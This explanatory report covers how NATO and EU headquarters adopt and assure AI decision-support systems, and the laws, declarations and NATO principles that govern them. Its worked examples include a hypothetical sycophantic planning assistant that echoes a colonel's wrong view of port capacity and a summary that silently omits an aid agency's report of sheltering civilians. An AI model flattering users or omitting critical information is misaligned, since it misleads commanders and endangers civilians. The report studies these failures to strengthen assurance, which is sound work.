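# European military AI policy and the assurance of decision-support systems in NATO and EU headquarters

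## AI advisers in NATO and EU headquarters

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a military decision which a person then takes. Commanders have used such software for decades, for example to forecast the weather or model a campaign. Newer systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, give much broader advice. They can summarise intelligence reports, draft parts of a plan and propose ways to carry out a mission, and the headquarters of NATO and the European Union (EU) are adopting them. Staff may rely on this advice too much, and the software may echo the opinion of whoever is asking. Somebody therefore has to gather evidence that a system deserves the reliance staff will place on it, and somebody has to accept that evidence. Who these people are depends on how the headquarters work, and NATO's work rather differently from the EU's.

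### NATO's command structure

The North Atlantic Council, where the 32 member governments sit, holds political authority in NATO, and the Military Committee advises it. NATO's *Allied Command Operations (ACO)* explains that two strategic commands sit under these bodies. Allied Command Operations plans and runs all NATO operations. Its head, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), is by tradition an American officer who also commands US forces in Europe. His headquarters, the Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), is near Mons in Belgium. Allied Command Transformation, in Norfolk, Virginia, develops doctrine and capabilities, including AI tools.

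Below SHAPE, which works at the strategic level, three joint force commands plan and conduct campaigns that combine land, sea and air forces. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Brunssum in the Netherlands focuses on the east, Naples on the southern flank, and Norfolk on the North Atlantic sea lanes. The Norfolk command is separate from Allied Command Transformation, which is in the same city. The air, land and maritime commands report directly to SACEUR. Ruiz Palmer and Simón (2026), in *Rebalancing NATO's Command*, trace that arrangement to a 2012 reform, which designed the joint force commands for expeditions abroad and left them without component commands of their own.

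Europeans will soon hold more of the posts that receive AI advice. In February 2026, NATO announced that Britain would take over the command in Norfolk and Italy the command in Naples, while Germany and Poland would share the command in Brunssum in rotation (NATO, 2026). The United States keeps the post of SACEUR and will lead all three component commands. The handovers will take place over the coming years, as officers rotate on the normal schedule.

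The division of labour within NATO matters for assuring an AI system because the evidence about a single system can easily end up in three places. Allied Command Transformation may develop a tool that the staff of a joint force command then use. The NATO Communications and Information Agency, which is outside the command structure, provides the fixed networks the tool runs on.

### The EU's smaller headquarters

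The EU has no counterpart to SHAPE. Its Military Staff in Brussels gives military advice and belongs to the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. The Military Planning and Conduct Capability (MPCC) has planned and commanded missions since 2017. One general heads both bodies and, according to the EEAS's *The Military Planning and Conduct Capability (MPCC)* (2025), answers to the Political and Security Committee, made up of member states' ambassadors. Most of the MPCC's work is training and assistance, for example for Ukraine and Somalia. It can also run two small "executive" operations or one medium-sized one. Executive operations have a mandate to act directly, by force if necessary, rather than only to train or advise others.

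The EU's Military Planning and Conduct Capability (MPCC) is tiny by NATO's standards. According to the EEAS's *Addendum to the European Union Military Staff (EUMS) Terms of Reference* (2023), the EU's member states approved increasing its permanent staff from 60 to 115 by 2024. A reform begun in 2011 cut NATO's command structure from 13,000 people to about 8,800.

The EU borrows operational headquarters from its member states and NATO. The EU Military Staff's magazine, *Impetus* (2024), describes how national headquarters run the naval operations, while SHAPE serves as the headquarters for Althea, the EU's operation in Bosnia and Herzegovina. EUNAVFOR's *Chain of Command* confirms that the commander of Atalanta, the counter-piracy operation in the Indian Ocean, works from Rota in Spain. EEAS's *EUNAVFOR Operation ASPIDES* (2025) lists Larissa in Greece as the headquarters for the Red Sea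 operation.

EU headquarters also borrow staff. In a 2024 exercise lasting less than four weeks, the Military Staff proposed a strategic option for stabilising a fictitious country and began drafting the military directive, then handed responsibility to the MPCC. About a hundred people, including officers sent by member states and by Eurocorps, a multinational headquarters in Strasbourg, produced an operation plan. Officers who arrive for a few weeks have little time to learn where software tends to go wrong. A system that supports an EU operation may also run on a Spanish or Greek network, so its assurer must first find out whose rules apply.

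### Forces under national law

Neither NATO nor the EU has an army of its own. States contribute forces, which remain subject to their national law, and may attach caveats restricting what those forces can do. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) counts caveats, international law and the mandate among the limits on a commander's freedom of action. Commanders are more limited in cyberspace, where nations keep operational control of offensive capabilities and a NATO commander can only request their effects. EU members also make the final decision on what they contribute.

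National caveats can bar one contingent from a course of action that the contingent next to it is free to take. Software with no record of these caveats may recommend a plan that looks excellent but that half the force is not allowed to carry out. Each contributing state may also want to examine for itself the evidence behind a system that helps direct its soldiers.

### How a staff reaches a decision

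Under the doctrine, planners first work out who the actors are, what they want, and which of the adversary's possible moves are most likely and which are most dangerous. Intelligence informs this stage and every later one. The commander then issues initial guidance, and a planning group drawn from across the staff begins what NATO calls mission analysis.

Much of that analysis is a chain of small inferences. In NATO's own example, planners note that the existing seaports can handle only limited traffic and deduce that large heavy forces cannot land there quickly. They conclude that engineers and other enabling troops must go in early to expand the ports, and that the plan needs an alternative. Where facts are missing, the planners make an assumption and record the risk that it is false. The commander takes part in person and validates the result.

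Next, the staff develop several courses of action, or ways to accomplish the mission. They test these in a wargame, playing through moves and countermoves, and use the results to correct the options, compare them and assess their risks. The commander chooses one, and the staff write it up first as a concept of operations, which is a short statement, and then as a full operation plan.

The commander chooses from a handful of options distilled from a mass of reports. An error in the port's capacity would have passed through deduction and conclusion into an option, and no one at the final briefing would have reason to recheck it. When headquarters plan one after another, NATO's rule of thumb allows each no more than a third of the available time to reach its commander's decision, leaving the rest for subordinates. This makes software that drafts quickly attractive but leaves little time to check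 the drafts.

### Where AI enters

AI was first used for routine tasks in this process and is gradually being used for higher-level ones. Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI FELIX, a tool that reads incoming correspondence, labels it by author, classification and subject, and forwards it to the right office. The command reports that the tool cut processing time by 80 per cent, but this figure measures the speed of sorting mail, not the quality of advice.

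A second tool, AIDA, comes closer to giving advice. It answers questions in ordinary language on NATO's classified network using retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a store of documents for relevant passages and a language model composes an answer from them, with citations. Officers can follow the citations back to the sources, but the method does not require them to, and the citations cannot reveal relevant documents that the search missed. Allied Command Transformation foresees each staff officer having a team of AI agents to do research, write briefings and coordinate feedback.

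Other projects involve intelligence and planning. One would apply prediction and image recognition to intelligence. Another is meant to run continuously, compare incoming data with a formal model of NATO's interests, and flag faint signs of trouble. In experimental wargames, staff have used generative AI to simulate both sides' strategies. SHAPE also uses the Maven Smart System (NATO MSS), an AI-enabled command platform from the American company Palantir, and its chief data officer leads the Maven task force, according to Gustave (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*.

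There is less public evidence on the use of AI to draft courses of action, the step nearest the commander. The software company Systematic (2026) reports that it demonstrated AI agents for intelligence analysis and operational planning at NATO headquarters in Brussels in June 2026. A vendor's account of its own demonstration does not establish that any headquarters uses the product for planning.

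NATO issued its planning doctrine that same month, without a separate section on AI. In an annex on future considerations, NATO asks planners to consider "the degree, areas, and focus of artificial intelligence and machine learning" in decision-making, and to integrate AI support for targeting. Those lines include no method for staff officers to check the software's output.

### Advice and autonomous weapons

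Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action and have often been the focus of public debate about military AI. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "decision support" for cases in which a person uses an AI system to make a decision, and excludes physical control such as guiding a missile in its final approach or steering a swarm of drones. NATO's definition of command likewise excludes software, because it describes an authority "vested in a member of the armed forces".

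The distinction establishes who decides, but not how far the decision is their own, since a system can influence it by leaving information out. The decision-support tasks that Probasco and colleagues list include choosing artillery targets and matching weapons to them. Suppose a system summarises the night's ten reports on a warehouse. Nine describe ammunition deliveries, and one, from an aid agency, mentions families sheltering in the basement. The summary omits the aid agency's report. The staff propose a strike, a lawyer reviews the file, the commander approves the strike, and a pilot drops the bomb, all without seeing that report.

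An AI handbook from the air-power centre JAPCC describes AI as a decision-support tool, "not an autonomous replacement for human judgment". This is a reasonably accurate description of today's systems, but it offers little reassurance because people's judgment depends on the information they receive.

### The vocabulary of assurance

Several terms recur in arguments about whether an AI adviser is fit to use. An imaginary assistant that summarises reports for planners at Brunssum will illustrate them.

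*Assurance* is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system meets stated requirements in its intended use. For the Brunssum assistant, trials on the kind of material its planners handle would contribute to assurance if they showed that it seldom omits a critical report. The intended use matters because, as Probasco and colleagues point out, a model trained on aerial images of flooded buildings in Houston will not necessarily work on images from Germany. An *assurance case* is the structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it.

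*Verification and validation* are two checks that are often grouped under one name. Verification tests whether developers built the system to its specification, and validation tests whether it meets its users' real need. An assistant could pass verification by producing a one-page summary within a minute, as its contract required, but fail validation because planners needed it to identify contradictions between reports. Validation is harder, and not only for AI. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, had ever been adequately validated.

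*Security accreditation* is formal permission to run a system on a classified network, based on the system's information security. An assistant accredited to handle secret reports at Brunssum may still summarise them badly.

*Human-machine teaming* means the division of work, authority and checking between people and an AI system. For example, an AI assistant might draft the analysis of ports, a logistics officer might compare every figure with its source, and the head of the planning group might have sole authority to approve the result. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders to judge the capabilities and limits of person and machine as a single system. Testing the software alone therefore covers only part of what needs to be assessed.

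*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss problems the machine fails to flag. For example, an officer who would once have telephoned the harbour master might instead copy the AI assistant's figure into the plan.

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to match its output to the user's stated or implied view, even when that view is wrong. For example, an assistant might correctly say that a port cannot take a heavy brigade when asked neutrally, but agree that it can when a colonel says so. Testers can measure this by taking the questions a system answers correctly when asked neutrally and finding the share it answers wrongly once the user states a wrong view. This share is the *flip rate*. If a system first answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then gets 20 of those 80 wrong after the user states a wrong view, its flip rate is 25 per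 cent.

Sycophantic AI systems are poorly suited to headquarters. NATO's planning process is designed around the commander, who issues guidance before the staff develop any options. A conscientious planner might paste that guidance into a prompt, which also gives the system a view to echo. If the resulting draft matches what the commander already thought, an officer prone to automation bias may well mistake it for an independent second opinion.

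## Which laws and declarations apply

Anyone assuring a planning assistant for a NATO or EU headquarters will find many texts about military AI but very little law. Treaties and EU regulations bind the governments they cover, whereas a declaration is a political commitment that a government can abandon without breaching a legal duty. The two laws European governments wrote specifically for AI, the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention, both exclude defence. The law of armed conflict does apply to headquarters, but its main treaty on attacks dates from 1977, and the drafters did not have advisory software in mind. Most of what governments have agreed specifically about decision-support systems is therefore in declarations.

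### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion applies whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor, and whether or not the system has been modified.

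EU legislators explained the exclusion in the Act's preamble. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the legislators considered public international law the more suitable framework for military AI.

Headquarters are exempt from Article 14 of the Act, though it would have suited them well. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to stay aware of "automation bias", particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions, much as a staff adviser does. The rule applies to a bank that scores loan applicants but not to SHAPE. Repealing the exclusion would not be enough to change that, because the Act's list of high-risk uses is civilian and does not include operational planning.

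### When a headquarters adopts a civilian model

Few headquarters will train a large language model from scratch. They will mostly buy one built for civilian customers. The exclusion depends on how people use a system, not on where it came from.

Suppose a company sells a writing assistant to businesses across the EU, and the command at Brunssum buys a copy for its planners. The company keeps all its duties towards its civilian customers, but Brunssum's use falls outside the Act, even if the software is identical. If the company had marketed the product to both businesses and armed forces from the start, it would still have to make the product comply, and Brunssum's use would still be exempt. If Brunssum lends its adapted version to a civil protection agency during a flood, that use comes under the Act, even if it lasts only a week, and the agency has to ensure that the system complies.

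The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The limit to exclusive use matters more to the EU's headquarters than to NATO's, because the Act covers EU institutions when they use AI, and the Military Planning and Conduct Capability (MPCC) belongs to a largely civilian service, the European External Action Service (EEAS). An assistant that military planners share with diplomats is no longer used exclusively for military purposes. If the personnel department used it to rank job applicants, the Act would classify that use as high-risk.

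A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, on which such products are built. A company that places one on the EU market must document it and tell the firms that build on it what it can and cannot do. For the most capable models, the company must also assess serious risks and report incidents. An assurer can and should ask the supplier for these documents. However, they describe the model in general, so they will not show how often an assistant leaves the one dissenting report out of a summary of ten. It is less clear whether these rules apply to a model that a company builds solely for armed forces, because Article 2(3) mentions AI "systems" but not models.

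### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence from the convention because the Council's founding statute of 1949 puts them outside its remit.

Unlike defence activities, national security activities may be excluded by a state only on the understanding that they respect international law and its own democratic institutions. An intelligence agency that uses AI to summarise reports at home might therefore be subject to those conditions, while a joint force command using the same software for an operation would have no obligations under the convention.

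### International humanitarian law

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, binds states whatever tools their staffs use. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Every EU member is a party, and so is every NATO member except the United States and Türkiye. Customary law binds those two states on many of the same points. NATO and the EU are not parties themselves, so the treaty duties rest with the states that send officers to their headquarters.

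Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes the staff as well as the commander. Even when they use software, they remain responsible for doing everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, for choosing means and methods that limit harm to civilians, and for calling off an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

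It is harder to say how much checking the law requires of someone who receives AI advice. Several NATO members, including Britain, declared when they ratified the protocol that commanders have to base decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. In the warehouse strike described earlier, the commander never saw the aid agency's report, but it was in the headquarters' files and an officer could have opened it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether it was reasonably available. Test results might settle the matter. If trials had shown that the assistant often dropped minority reports, relying on the summary alone would be hard to defend.

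Taylor Kate Woodcock of the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, has found that sustained reliance on AI can slowly and subtly change how legal assessments are made, because the software influences the facts commanders use to judge whether a target is lawful and how much harm is proportionate (Asser Institute, 2026). AI may also remove the pauses in which somebody would have verified a target. Her colleague Marta Bo has studied criminal responsibility. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and an officer who believed a faulty recommendation may have made an honest mistake of fact. Automation bias can thus contribute to an unlawful strike and make it harder to convict anyone for it.

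Most of the advice a headquarters receives does not concern attacks. If an assistant overstates a port's capacity and a brigade waits on its ships for a week, nobody has broken humanitarian law.

### Whether weapons review reaches software that advises

Article 36 of the same protocol comes closest to a legal duty of assurance. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system counts as any of these.

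On a narrow reading, decision-support software is not a means or method of warfare and needs no weapons review. Software that summarises reports injures nobody, and armies do not submit maps or spreadsheets for review. Reviewing every program that informs a decision would also leave little time for reviewing weapons. The broad reading rests on the word "method". The International Committee of the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I takes "methods and means" to include both weapons in the widest sense and the way forces use them. Software that nominates targets changes how forces use their artillery, so this reading would cover it. A state that reviewed the gun and the shell, but not the program that proposes where to fire them, would miss much of what determines whether an attack is lawful.

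The broad reading of Article 36 is convincing for target nomination but much less so for the other software staff officers use. AI FELIX, the NATO tool that sorts incoming mail, is plainly not a method of warfare. An assistant that drafts courses of action is somewhere in between, and Article 36 contains no test for such cases. Although lawyers have not agreed, some states are already developing new review procedures and legal assessments for decision-support systems, according to the Asser Institute, which wants them to share what they learn.

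A state that reads Article 36 broadly will still get limited evidence from its reviews. Reviewers ask whether the law would prohibit a use, and a planning assistant can be sycophantic without being unlawful. The duty to review also falls on states, so NATO has no such duty when it buys a system for common use. Article 36 also does not require a state to share the results of a review with its allies.

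### The US-led declaration of 2023

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including most members of NATO and the EU. It is not legally binding, but it is one of the more useful declarations for an assurer because it expressly covers decision-support systems as well as weapons.

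The training commitment covers people who approve the use of a system as well as those who operate it. They should understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements suited to the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. At Brunssum, the people trained would include the head of the planning group and perhaps the commander. Endorsing states also undertake to give each system explicit, well-defined uses and to test it rigorously for those uses throughout its life. Their defence personnel should be able to audit how developers built it. If a system keeps learning or updating, the state should check that its critical safety features have not degraded.

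The endorsers agreed to take steps "such as legal reviews" for military AI capabilities in general. This wording avoids the dispute over Article 36, since a state can review a planning assistant without first deciding whether it is a method of warfare. However, the declaration leaves each state to decide how many hours of training are enough, what error rate is acceptable and who signs the approval.

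The United States, the declaration's sponsor, has suspended its efforts on it despite considerable support from like-minded states, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The other governments' endorsements still stand.

### The Hague and Seoul

The Netherlands started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), open to companies, academics and civil society as well as governments. Each of the first three summits produced a text without legal force.

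The states that endorsed the Call to Action at the 2023 summit in The Hague recognised that AI can influence decisions, and undertook to keep humans responsible and accountable for them. They also asked for human oversight that allows for people's limited time and capacity, which is sensible for a headquarters that plans under time pressure. The Call to Action set no standard for training.

More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Call to Action, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn, reports that China was not among the endorsers at the first two summits. RSIS is probably right about the Hague summit, since Reuters itself reported in February 2023 that China had signed.

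At Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a Blueprint for Action. They agreed to maintain appropriate human involvement in the development and use of military AI, including human judgement and control over the use of force. They also wanted relevant personnel to be able to understand, explain, trace and trust a system's outputs. The first three are useful requirements for a decision-support system. Requiring trust makes little sense unless the system must also deserve it, because officers with automation bias already trust such systems too readily.

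### What the A Coruña text asks for

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, is the most detailed of the three. One of its 28 paragraphs deals directly with decision-support systems, which "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". How much human involvement is appropriate depends on the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue.

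The text is unusually specific about training. It covers people who operate military AI and everyone in the chain of command, and includes "a structured training and familiarisation phase before operational use". An EU operation that relies on borrowed officers would struggle to find time for this phase. The document also recommends involving relevant personnel in development and testing, which would give planners a say in the software before they use it.

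Several other paragraphs describe evidence that an assurer could ask to see:

- a risk assessment from before deployment, updated as the system and its surroundings change
- test results tied to the defined uses for which someone has validated the system
- certification, where appropriate, against requirements proportionate to the risks and benefits
- audit trails and a procedure for reporting incidents

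The document's recommendation on legal reviews keeps the traditional wording, "weapons, means, and methods of warfare", so a state that reads Article 36 narrowly can endorse the document and still leave its planning assistants unreviewed. The section on assurance contains a warning that AI capabilities may advance faster than the methods for assuring them, and mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. It includes no guidance for states on what to do if that happens.

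The document invites governments to "ensure" training but only to "consider" risk assessments and "promote" testing. It does not mention automation bias by name, although the US-led declaration had included it in 2023.

### Why only 35 of 85 states endorsed it at the close

Of the 85 states that attended, 35 had endorsed the document when the summit closed. The United States and China were not among the 35. Dawn reports no explanation from either government, so any account of their motives is partly guesswork.

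The evidence is better on why other countries hesitated. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions in particular the possible annexation of Greenland, which worried European governments at the time. RSIS adds that organisers had planned the summit for the second half of 2025, and that it had lost some momentum by the time it took place.

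The text was also harder to sign. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries do not. A promise to test systems within defined uses can require money and time that a general promise to be responsible does not.

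Some observers blamed the parallel talks at the United Nations for drawing states away from REAIM. RSIS rejects this explanation because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both processes. The United States' hostility to UN involvement in AI may partly explain its position, but according to Just Security, it has not rejected REAIM in the same way.

The figure of 35 soon went out of date because states can endorse the document after the summit. RSIS counted 40 states by 26 February. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's undated list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), includes 45 states, among them Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Türkiye and Ukraine.

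The list of endorsing states includes 22 of the EU's 27 members and 24 of NATO's 32. The missing EU members are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, all of which also belong to NATO. The other missing NATO members are Montenegro, North Macedonia and the United States. Finland and Norway both border Russia and endorsed, so fear of Russia alone probably doesn't explain why the five EU members did not.

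SACEUR comes from a country that has not endorsed *Pathways to Action*. Germany and Poland will share the command at Brunssum, but only Germany has endorsed the document. If planners there relied on it to justify a training phase for their assistant, a Polish commander could reply that Poland never agreed to it. NATO's own policies cover officers from both countries, so they are a firmer basis for a shared requirement.

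### What the Global Commission wanted

The Dutch government launched a Global Commission on REAIM in 2023 to give the summits expert advice. The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. The title refers to building responsibility into a system from the earliest planning stage, an idea that the A Coruña text adopts.

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), the commission's secretariat, presents the summit as a success for the report. It treats the outcome document's reference to the report as evidence of a direct contribution to policy (HCSS, 2026). RSIS compared the two texts and was less positive. By its count, states took up two of the commission's five core recommendations: to anchor military AI in ethics and international law, and to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life.

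States left out the other three:

- a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise nuclear weapons
- a permanent mechanism for dialogue
- a centralised network of experts to spread knowledge and build capacity

RSIS were not surprised by the omission of the nuclear recommendation, since every nuclear-armed state had voted against a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained. The omission is still a step back from Seoul, where endorsers had affirmed human control over nuclear decisions, though without a treaty. RSIS attribute the other two omissions to the cost of sustaining new international bodies.

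The loss of the expert network matters most in practice to someone assuring a planning assistant. A small state that contributes officers to a headquarters may have nobody who can judge a vendor's test results, and a shared pool of experts could have helped. *Pathways to Action* does encourage regional centres, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, which are a looser form of the same idea. UNIDIR also opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva in June 2026, which Just Security describes as a permanent platform for research and discussion.

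### The Paris declaration of 2025

France launched the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems at the AI Action Summit in February 2025. About two dozen states endorsed it at first, many of them European. It is a political commitment, like the REAIM texts.

The declaration's endorsers affirm that responsibility can never pass to a machine. They promise not to let an autonomous weapon make life-and-death decisions completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. A headquarters that uses AI only for advice keeps this promise because a person always makes the decision, and it would do so even if that person approved every recommendation within five seconds.

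### The UN resolutions

The UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions on military AI every year since 2024, led by South Korea and the Netherlands. The resolutions are non-binding. They mostly call for further discussion, so they contain no requirement that an assurer could test a system against.

The first resolution, 79/239, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), lists the United States among its sponsors. HCSS gives the vote as 159 to two, with five abstentions. The resulting report, the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), summarises states' submissions but does not commit any state to its contents.

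The United States had moved from support to opposition by the second General Assembly resolution on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States and Russia were the notable opponents when the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, considered it in November 2025. The United States argued that letting the UN determine the future of AI would grossly violate national sovereignty. China voted in favour. The Assembly adopted the text that December as resolution 80/58, which convened a three-day informal exchange in Geneva.

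That exchange, in June 2026, was the first UN meeting on the subject, and the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes presentations on systems that recommend courses of action to commanders. Many participants worried that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement. The meeting considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but reached no consensus. Bo, who attended for the Asser Institute, welcomed the attention to decision-support systems after years in which diplomats had focused on autonomous weapons.

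The First Committee approved a third resolution on 30 October 2026, with 171 states in support. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. This partly meets the Global Commission's wish for a permanent mechanism.

The older UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons are unlikely to produce a treaty covering systems that give advice, because their mandate concerns weapons and they work by consensus. In November 2026 they ended in an agreement that CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls watered-down, after opposition from the United States and Russia. The agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

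### Whether voluntary texts change anything

The case for voluntary texts is that the meetings around them produce material that governments can use. UNIDIR (2026) cites the regional consultations that prepared for the A Coruña summit. Afina (2026) reports on the 2025 round in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, including data on which kinds of assurance matter most to participants when states buy different AI capabilities. At the summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies, intended to help governments buy AI responsibly.

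The day before the summit, HCSS ran a workshop on a chart that records who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed at each stage of a system's life. Such a chart could help NATO, because the bodies that share responsibility for a tool may each assume that another has accepted the evidence.

NATO's principles for AI began as a voluntary political commitment, but a chief of defence can order subordinates to follow them. Spain's chief of defence, Teodoro López Calderón, told the summit that Spain had adopted and expanded the principles. He called them "mandatory requirements" for any AI system within the Alliance, in a speech published in Revista Española de Defensa's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026).

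The United States is the main example in the case against relying on declarations. It wrote the 2023 declaration, endorsed the Hague and Seoul texts, and sponsored the first UN resolution. By mid-2026 it had suspended work on its own declaration, declined to endorse the A Coruña text and boycotted the Geneva exchange, all lawfully. Meanwhile, according to Klare, American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran. No declaration entitled an ally to see how they had tested the system or trained its users. In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson sees military AI as a test of the credibility of multilateral cooperation.

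Governments can also attend only a limited number of processes. Just Security warns of fatigue, because working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space already compete for the same diplomats. HCSS is more hopeful that forums can reinforce each other if someone coordinates them. Kenya will host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, so the overlap will continue.

The sceptics are right that nobody can enforce these declarations, and the supporters' examples are mostly guidelines, workshops and reports. None shows a headquarters rejecting or changing a system because of a declaration. However, states have written in these declarations that approvers need training and that test results hold only for defined uses, and a ministry can copy both points into a directive or a contract. An assurer whose government has endorsed a declaration should ask which national order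 puts it into effect and who has to sign.

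## NATO's principles and the approval of its Maven system

NATO's members adopted a shared set of rules for military AI, the six Principles of Responsible Use, in October 2021 as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. The principles are short and general, and NATO has spent five years trying to turn them into procedures that project teams can follow. Meanwhile, it bought the Maven Smart System (NATO MSS), gave it to more than 10,000 users and approved it for its classified network. Maven is therefore the best case for testing whether the principles affect which systems a headquarters may use.

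### What the principles would require of an AI adviser

NATO wrote the principles as a commitment that covers every AI application the alliance or its members develop or consider for deployment, at each stage of its life. They therefore apply to a planning assistant as much as to a drone. They are a baseline and do not change existing national and international obligations. The imaginary assistant that summarises reports for planners at Brunssum shows what each principle would mean in practice.

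*Lawfulness* means developing and using AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply. This adds little to states' existing duties. The legal questions depend on what the planners use the assistant for, so someone still has to list those uses.

The principle of *responsibility and accountability* calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Evidence of compliance is easy to produce but may be worth very little. The headquarters could make a logistics officer responsible for every figure in the assistant's drafts, but if she receives forty pages just one hour before the briefing, her signature identifies who will be blamed for an error without showing that she was able to check the figures.

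*Explainability and traceability* means that people can understand an application well enough for its purpose and review how it works, and that NATO, a member state or both verify and validate it. At Brunssum, the system would have to keep the planner's question, the model version, the documents it retrieved and the answer. A reviewer could then trace a wrong port capacity back to an outdated survey, but could not trace an omission in the same way.

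*Reliability* is the most useful principle for an assurer. An application must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and its safety, security and robustness are subject to testing within those cases for as long as it is in service. "Helping the planners" is too vague, but "summarising up to fifty logistics reports and keeping every contradiction between them" is specific enough for a tester to measure how often the assistant fails. A tester could also measure its flip rate. However, NATO set no thresholds, so an assistant could pass whether it drops one contradiction in ten or one in a thousand.

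*Governability* covers appropriate interaction between people and machines, the ability to detect unintended consequences, and the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An off switch is a real safeguard on a drone but much less useful for a decision-support system, because a bad recommendation may have been in the operation plan for a week before anyone switches the system off. Detection therefore matters more for decision support. Someone at Brunssum would need to compare a sample of the assistant's summaries with the original reports regularly, or the headquarters would not learn what the summaries leave out.

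Under the principle of *bias mitigation*, Allies promised to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and data sets, which they explained as bias against people's individual traits, such as gender or ethnicity. The phrase "any unintended bias in the development and use of AI applications" could be read to include automation bias, where an officer trusts the software too much, but that reading would be strained.

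The 2021 strategy separately commits NATO to carrying out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI. This may be the easiest commitment to check, because it only requires finding out whether someone completed an assessment before the system's first use.

### From principles to procedure

In 2022 NATO created the Data and AI Review Board to put the principles into practice. Each member state nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. According to NATO's summary of its role, the board writes toolkits and a certification standard, guides NATO's own bodies and gives allies a place to compare methods. It must do this without raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. The summary lists no power to block a system.

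The board began work on the certification standard on 7 February 2023, and NATO expected it to be ready by the end of that year. The standard was meant to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", especially for governability, traceability and reliability.

NATO planned a process standard, which sets out how a team should work. Such a standard might require a risk assessment, a record of the training data and a test plan, but it would not necessarily limit how often the finished product may be wrong. Unless the standard set a maximum, a team could follow every step and still deliver an assistant with a flip rate of 40 per cent. A process standard is still worth having, because it would at least require teams to record what they tested.

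The standard was not announced as finished by the end of 2023. In May 2024, Nguyen presented the alliance's milestones on behalf of NATO headquarters in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (2024) and did not list a completed standard among them. In the same slides, Nguyen describes AI as "still a black box", which affects decision-makers' trust, and acknowledges that the technology is developing faster than the rules.

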